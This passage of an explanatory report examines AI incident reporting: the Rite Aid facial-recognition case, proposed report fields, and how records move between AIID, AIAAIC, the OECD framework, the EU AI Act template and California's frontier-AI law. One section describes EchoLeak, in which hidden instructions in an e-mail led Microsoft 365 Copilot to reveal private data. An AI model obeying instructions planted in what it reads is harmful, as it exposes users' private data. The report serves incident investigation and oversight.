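| Reporter | FTC | Yes |
| Existing safeguards | A "bad match" button that staff did not have to use in practice | Yes |
| AI actors | Rite Aid as deployer; developer "Unnamed" in the database | Partly |
| Affected stakeholders | Shoppers, who were not the system's users | Yes |
| Incident response | Use stopped in 2020; five-year ban | Yes |
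| Ethical impact | No assessment | No |

Public sources fill most of the context fields, but few of the technical ones and only some of the severity factors. According to the FTC, Rite Aid kept no accurate records of what happened after alerts and did not track false matches, so it could not have supplied the missing numbers even if it had been willing. According to Manatt's summary, one person set off more than 1,000 alerts, nearly 5% of all alerts in that period, which gives a rough estimate of more than 20,000 in total. Nobody can say how many of them led to a search or an accusation.

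The definition of "exposed population size" is also a problem. Dixon and Frase define it as the number of people adversely affected, but the name suggests everyone the cameras scanned, a number that could be thousands of times larger.

Separate start and end dates are better than a single date. The AI Incident Database dates the Rite Aid incident to 20 December 2023, the day after the FTC announced the settlement. Dixon and Frase's endnote dates the same record to 5 April 2011, before Rite Aid began using the system.

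The table lists the three types of harm that Dixon and Frase name for this case. Another coder could add reputational harm, because employees publicly accused customers of shoplifting.

### What regulators would have to add

CSET's summary recommends that governments publish mandatory reporting formats based on the components and set up an independent agency to uncover facts that reporters cannot know at the time. Dixon and Frase model the agency on the NTSB. Its investigators would examine how far people relied on the AI system, which safeguards failed, and how many people the system affected. In the Rite Aid case, such an agency might have obtained the developer's documents, but it could not have recovered records that the company never kept.

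The formats need more work than the first recommendation implies. Dixon and Frase specify what a report should cover and provide short lists of categories for the type of event and the type of harm. For most other fields, they give only examples. They leave regulators to choose between multiple-choice questions, free text and rating scales, and to decide how detailed the answers should be. They don't specify a file format for exchanging records or a record identifier, without which it would be hard to tell whether two reports in a database describe the same event.

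Dixon and Frase kept the list general because they think people are more likely to use a simple taxonomy than a sophisticated one. The trouble coders had with ADREP's roughly 2,600 terms partly supports this view. But the 2024 paper also contains a good argument against leaving the details to each regulator. More than half of US states based mandatory hospital reporting on one national list of serious events. Some used the list as written, some changed it, and others used it as a starting point for their own. Dixon and Frase concluded that these differences made it hard to combine the data. Their own list could cause the same problem unless a central authority also sets the categories.

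The template in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) fills some of these gaps. The authority that receives the first report gives it an identifier, which the company quotes in its follow-up and final reports. Reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and the authority can export the record in a machine-readable format. Because a reporter may not be able to tell at first how many people were harmed or how far the harm can be remedied, Sidhu and colleagues suggest making such fields optional or leaving them for a later report.

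### Can model documentation explain an event?

A model card describes a product in general. It can rarely explain why an accident happened on a particular day, because the card was the same the day before.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, work out what an investigator would need instead. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by acting on their own, for example by browsing the web or running code. The researchers sort the causes of their failures into three groups:

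- *System factors* come from how developers trained and built the agent, including its standing instructions and the code that connects it to its tools.
- *Contextual factors* come from the particular task, tools and information.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action. The term doesn't imply that an agent thinks like a person.

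Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an e-mail with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for the user's own, or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The two failures may need different repairs.

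To find out, investigators would need Copilot's activity logs, including the e-mail, the intermediate prompts and the outputs. They would also need documents showing how Microsoft's defences worked before and after the fix, and Copilot's written reasoning, although this does not always match how a model reached its answer.

Ezell and colleagues want reports to link to published model and system cards and to include the exact version of the model and system, non-sensitive settings, the tools the agent used, and logs with private details removed. Developers would keep the full logs and a history of changes, and show them to investigators on request. Dixon and Frase similarly suggested in 2024 exploring an equivalent of the flight recorder that takes a "snapshot" of a model during an incident, but the 2025 list has no field for such a snapshot.

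Full logs can contain users' private data, and companies do not keep them for long. In 2025, the AI developer Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage entirely. A report that arrives after a few months may therefore come after the logs have been deleted, whatever fields it includes.

Model cards are still useful for comparing many events. With enough reports, an analyst could check whether models without a certain safeguard cause more than their share of harm. But Dixon and Frase also want reports to support root cause analysis of single events, and model cards are not enough for that.

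If nobody exploited the flaw against a real customer, EchoLeak was a hazard rather than a near miss, and Microsoft would not have had to report it under Dixon and Frase's proposal.

### What a form cannot settle

An incident report form is useful only if someone fills it in. Wei and Heim reviewed the rules around such forms in nine industries, including nuclear power, aviation, medicines and dams. They chose their examples from the United States and did not weigh costs against benefits, so the review shows what other industries have tried rather than what would work best for AI.

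People who know about a problem often don't report it to the government. In a European survey, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a public authority. Citizen reports about AI would probably go mostly to the company that runs the app, so an official database wouldn't include them unless companies passed them on.

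Who receives a report affects what people are willing to say in it. Regulators usually receive mandatory reports, because they can punish companies. Agencies without that power, such as NASA, are better at collecting candid accounts. Dixon and Frase want reports to serve both learning and accountability, but Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely manage both and suggest a separate system for each. Both systems could use the same nine components, though people would probably fill them in more frankly in the one meant for learning.

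Companies also exploit vague thresholds. Some US states did not require companies to report thefts of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the criminals had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in the states that closed this loophole.

Legal protection encourages reporting, but it may not be enough. In one survey of health care staff, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report if courts could not demand the reports. Yet when the US railway regulator copied ASRS, with NASA again running the system, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, because developers compete fiercely, guard technical details and have almost no trade unions, which help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

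## Can AI incident records be exchanged between databases and official forms?

Records already pass between AI incident databases, but only when a person re-enters them. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 657 incidents by May 2024, 25 of them submitted by AIAAIC, another public repository. In aviation, an airline's software can export a file that any authority with ECCAIRS can open, so nobody has to re-enter the record.

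*Interoperability* is the ability of two databases to exchange records without losing or changing their meaning. The databases need matching fields, so that both have a place to record a company's name, for example. They also need matching categories, because "severe" in one database might mean "moderate" in another. Finally, they need the same rules for which events to include and for whether a thousand similar failures make one record or a thousand.

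### Three public databases

AIID compiles its incident records from press reports and other public documents. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it and group it with others about the same event. In June 2023 the database had more than 2,500 reports on about 540 incidents, according to *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023). More than 99% of the reports were in English. By September 2024 the database had grown to 759 incidents.

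The core record consists of a number, a title, a description, a date, the alleged deployer and developer of the system, and the parties allegedly harmed or nearly harmed. Annotators can add fields from optional taxonomies, two of which CSET wrote. A third, Goals, Methods and Failures, covers what a system was for, which techniques it used and why it failed.

CSET's trained annotators applied their first taxonomy to 100 incidents. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page shows that they found harm in 41 and a near miss in 15. They marked the other 44 "unclear/unknown", meaning they could not tell from the public record whether the event had harmed anyone. A better format for exchanging records would not supply this missing information.

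They also graded severity, from "negligible" to "critical", but the grades include harm that almost happened. An event that nearly killed a few people counts as "severe", the same grade as one that did kill a few people. Anyone who exports the severity field without the near-miss field will overstate the harm.

CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents with its second taxonomy before the work ended in June 2024. Two people independently classified each incident, and colleagues then reviewed the result. An event counted as AI harm only if it involved an identifiable victim and a harm, or potential harm, that followed directly from an AI system's behaviour. Many incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) did not qualify. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* contain 268 entries for the sector in which an incident occurred, but only 174 of them belong to incidents that met the definition. CSET would also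 exclude a formula for kidney function that for decades underestimated the risk to African-American patients, because such a formula is not AI.

Even CSET's two taxonomies don't match without conversion. The first rated a system's autonomy as high, medium or low, while the second uses Levels 1 to 3, with Level 1 the most autonomous. A program that treated a higher number as more autonomy would reverse the ratings.

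Near misses are harder to convert because definitions of the term differ. Hoffmann and Frase describe a self-driving car that runs a red light when nobody is near the junction. They call this a "harm issue" rather than a near miss, since no one was in imminent danger. Under Dixon and Frase's 2025 definition, which is based on the absence of harm, it would probably be a near miss.

AIAAIC ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") has a wide scope. In September 2024 it held 1,009 incidents and 411 longer-running "issues". It publishes them in an online spreadsheet with columns including country, sector, technology and purpose. The spreadsheet has no column for the people harmed, and only paying members can see the data on types of harm.

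The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects events from news outlets in real time. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, count 27 criteria in its records, including severity, type of harm, industry and affected groups. The severity field mostly concerns physical harm and runs from hazard to injury to death, so it describes a car crash better than discrimination by a hiring tool. The monitor did not accept reports from the public when they wrote, but the OECD planned to allow them.

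### Five shared fields, or six?

In their first comparison, Agarwal and Nene found six fields that AIID and AIAAIC share: number, title, description, date, deployer and developer. They compared the databases again in a second paper from the same year, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), but the table there shows only five shared fields, omitting the description.

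The difference seems to come from an AIAAIC column called "Description/links". The first comparison treats it as a description, while the second treats it as a link to a description elsewhere and so marks AIAAIC as having no summary. Two researchers who knew both databases well mapped the same column differently, which is a reason to record a crosswalk's mapping rules as well as its results.

The second paper proposes a standard schema of 30 fields, four of which hold details about the submitter and stay private. Eight fields record different types of harm. By the paper's count, neither database had a field for these six items:

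- the version of the AI application
- the severity of the incident
- its causes
- harm to property
- psychological harm
- harm to human rights

The list describes AIID's core record fairly but leaves out the optional taxonomies. CSET's first taxonomy recorded severity, causes within the AI system and psychological harm for its 100 incidents, but most of AIID's incidents have no such annotation. Software version seems to be missing from both databases, which matters because a developer may have replaced the faulty version by the time anyone reads the report.

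The table below shows what would happen to an AIID record if it were moved to AIAAIC. The example is AIID's incident 543, an event recorded in both databases, in which a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media in May 2023 and US share prices dipped briefly. The entries are simplified illustrations, not copies of either database's record.

| AIID field | Example entry | AIAAIC field | Result |
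|---|---|---|---|
| Incident number | 543 | AIAAIC's own number | Changed |
| Title | Fake image of Pentagon explosion | Headline | Kept |
| Description | Short account of the event | Description/links | Kept as text, or reduced to a link |
| Date | 22 May 2023 | Occurred | Probably reduced to 2023 |
| Alleged deployer | Unknown | Deployer(s) | Kept, without "alleged" |
| Alleged developer | Unknown | Developer(s) | Kept, without "alleged" |
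| Alleged harmed or nearly harmed parties | Investors, the public | None | Lost |

The date counts as a shared field, but Agarwal and Nene selected AIAAIC's records by searching the column for "2024", which suggests that it holds only years. If so, a record transferred to AIAAIC loses its day and month, and transferring it back can't restore them. The missing word "alleged" matters little here because nobody knows who made the image. In a case like Rite Aid's, however, the same transfer could make a newspaper's accusation against a named company look like an established fact.

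"Deployer" is also ambiguous for this event. One coder might enter the account that posted the image, and another the company that offered the image generator. Both entries would be acceptable in matching fields, but the records would disagree.

A record moved from AIAAIC to AIID would lose its country, sector, technology and purpose unless somebody added them through an optional taxonomy. Neither schema has a field for the other database's record number, so software looking for duplicates would have to compare titles and dates, and could easily count the Pentagon image twice.

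### Which events belong in a database

AIID and AIAAIC both show a steep rise in AI incidents, but their totals differ substantially. Hoffmann and Frase think that different definitions and different ways of collecting reports are the likely reasons. Agarwal and Nene give several examples of AIAAIC records that a stricter database might exclude:

- smog from gas turbines at a data centre of the AI company xAI
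- industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre
- Adobe's use of competitors' images to train its image generator
- a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over training data
- scientific papers published with introductions written by AI

They argue that the smog and the waste are not AI incidents because no AI application caused them. They also doubt that the copyright lawsuit fits the OECD's definition.

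The OECD's published wording could also support the opposite view. It covers events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm "directly or indirectly". The harms include damage to the environment and breaches of intellectual property law. If xAI used the data centre to develop its models, the smog might qualify as an indirect harm. The lawsuit might qualify if the court found a breach. Two databases could therefore adopt the same definition and still include different events.

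Two databases could agree on which events qualify and still divide them into records differently. AIID lists Rite Aid's nearly eight years of false matches as one incident, but another database could reasonably have a separate record for each customer whom staff searched. The two databases' totals would then measure different things, even if all their fields matched.

In *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (September 2025), Agarwal and Nene still found no globally accepted definition of an AI incident and no common schema for incident databases, although the OECD had already published a framework intended to provide such a schema.

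### The OECD's common framework

Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible criteria from four sources: AIID, the OECD's incident monitor, its product recalls portal and its framework for classifying AI systems. They kept ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 that they considered important. Anyone may report incidents using the resulting reporting framework, and governments may use it for mandatory or voluntary schemes.

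Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory:

- title
- description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- information about the submitter
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

For the Pentagon image, AIID's core record could supply the title and description, and its press reports could serve as the supporting material. Someone would have to analyse the event again to code the severity, the type of harm and the role of the AI system. That role could be "direct cause" or "overreliance and intentional misuse", and the form allows a coder to choose several options.

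The optional criteria include the date, the country, the name and version of the system, and the organisations that built or used it, so a valid report could omit them all. The 29 criteria do not include an incident number. The OECD's framework requires only the title from the five fields in Agarwal and Nene's shorter list, so the people running a second database might be unable to tell which event a report describes. The OECD allows others to make more criteria mandatory, and a national authority that wants to exchange records would be wise to start with the date and the name of the system.

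The options in the severity field are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. The OECD counts near misses as hazards, so a CSET near miss would be transferred as a "hazard" or "serious hazard". Anyone who later imported the record into another database could not tell whether something had nearly gone wrong or a developer had only found a flaw.

The framework has no legal force. The OECD's own catalogue entry, *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*, lists it as active and non-binding.

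### The European Union's template

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the companies that developed them, to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft template for these reports.

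The template starts with the authority's reference number, several dates, contact details and a choice of eight classes of serious incident, such as death or harm to property. The next fields are for the system's name, intended purpose and software version. The provider describes in free text what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause, and later adds the findings of its investigation. A few fields, such as a serial number and a "manufacturer awareness date", seem to come from forms for physical products.

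The European Commission wants its reporting scheme to match the OECD's "wherever possible" (*Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, 2025). The EU's "serious incident" covers nearly the same four groups of harm as the OECD's "serious AI incident", so software could fill in the OECD's severity field automatically. The forms match less well. The EU template has no fields for a title or supporting documents, both of which the OECD requires. The EU category "harm to a person's health" includes serious psychological illness, which the OECD separates from physical harm. The EU template records the cause in the narrative, so someone would have to code it by hand.

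The template's field for the "estimated number of users affected" could mislead, because the people whom an AI system harms are often not its users. At Rite Aid, shop staff used the system but customers were harmed, so a provider who read the field literally could enter zero.

The draft guidance also narrows what providers must report. An infringement of fundamental rights counts only if it interferes significantly with those rights on a large scale, so a single wrongful arrest after a false facial match could appear in AIID without being reportable. Providers do not have to report harm caused by users' unexpected errors. They also do not have to report near misses, because a serious incident requires actual harm.

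Providers report to the authority of each country where the incident occurred. A biased recruitment tool used in five countries could therefore lead to five reports, each with its own reference number, for what would be one incident in AIID. An authority would need a way to group these reports, as ECCAIRS users do with a shared file number.

Reports can also change after filing. Providers normally have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but only ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An early report may be incomplete, and the final one may conclude that the event was not reportable. Any database that imported the first version would need a way to correct or withdraw it.

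*Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duty to report incidents. But the National Law Review reports that the EU has since postponed its rules for many high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It is not clear whether providers of the postponed systems must report incidents in the meantime. The Commission took comments on the template until November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026.

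A second EU form covers the largest general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission published it in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Reports on this form go to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes changes under which the AI Office will also receive some reports about AI systems directly. So the EU will have to combine records from two forms and many offices before outsiders can exchange records with it.

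It is still disputed which incidents must be reported under the EU AI Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

### California's four entries

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers developers of the most powerful models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody could soon die or be seriously hurt, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Cal OES's page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports in confidence.

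The statute, which the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the form to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. The statute does not require separate fields for the model, type of harm, severity or place, so unless the office adds them, an analyst would have to extract these details from the statement.

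The question about internal use has no equivalent in the OECD framework, the EU's template for high-risk systems or the core records of AIID and AIAAIC. Answers to it could reveal incidents the press seldom hears about, those inside a company before it releases a model.

| | OECD framework | EU template (high-risk systems) | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | 29 criteria, seven mandatory | Dates, contacts, system details, class of harm, narratives | Four required entries |
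| Who reports | Anyone | Providers | Frontier developers; the public may also report |
| Status in late 2026 | Non-binding | Draft of 2025; rules for many systems postponed | In force |
| Access | Depends on who runs the scheme | Reports go to authorities | Confidential; yearly totals from 2027 |

### Who may see the reports

Confidentiality may limit exchange more than differences between forms do. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year. In the EU, providers must report to authorities, and the Commission's template does not mark any part of the form for publication.

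Records could move more easily from the databases to authorities than the other way. An authority can download AIID's weekly snapshots and check whether the press has already covered an event that a company reports. To make this check simple, a form would need a field for the event's AIID or AIAAIC number, but neither the EU's template nor California's list of required entries includes one. The OECD's form could include a link to the database record in its supporting material.

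Outsiders can't make the same check on California's figures. If the state announces ten critical safety incidents for a year, researchers who add them to AIID's total won't know how many they have counted twice.
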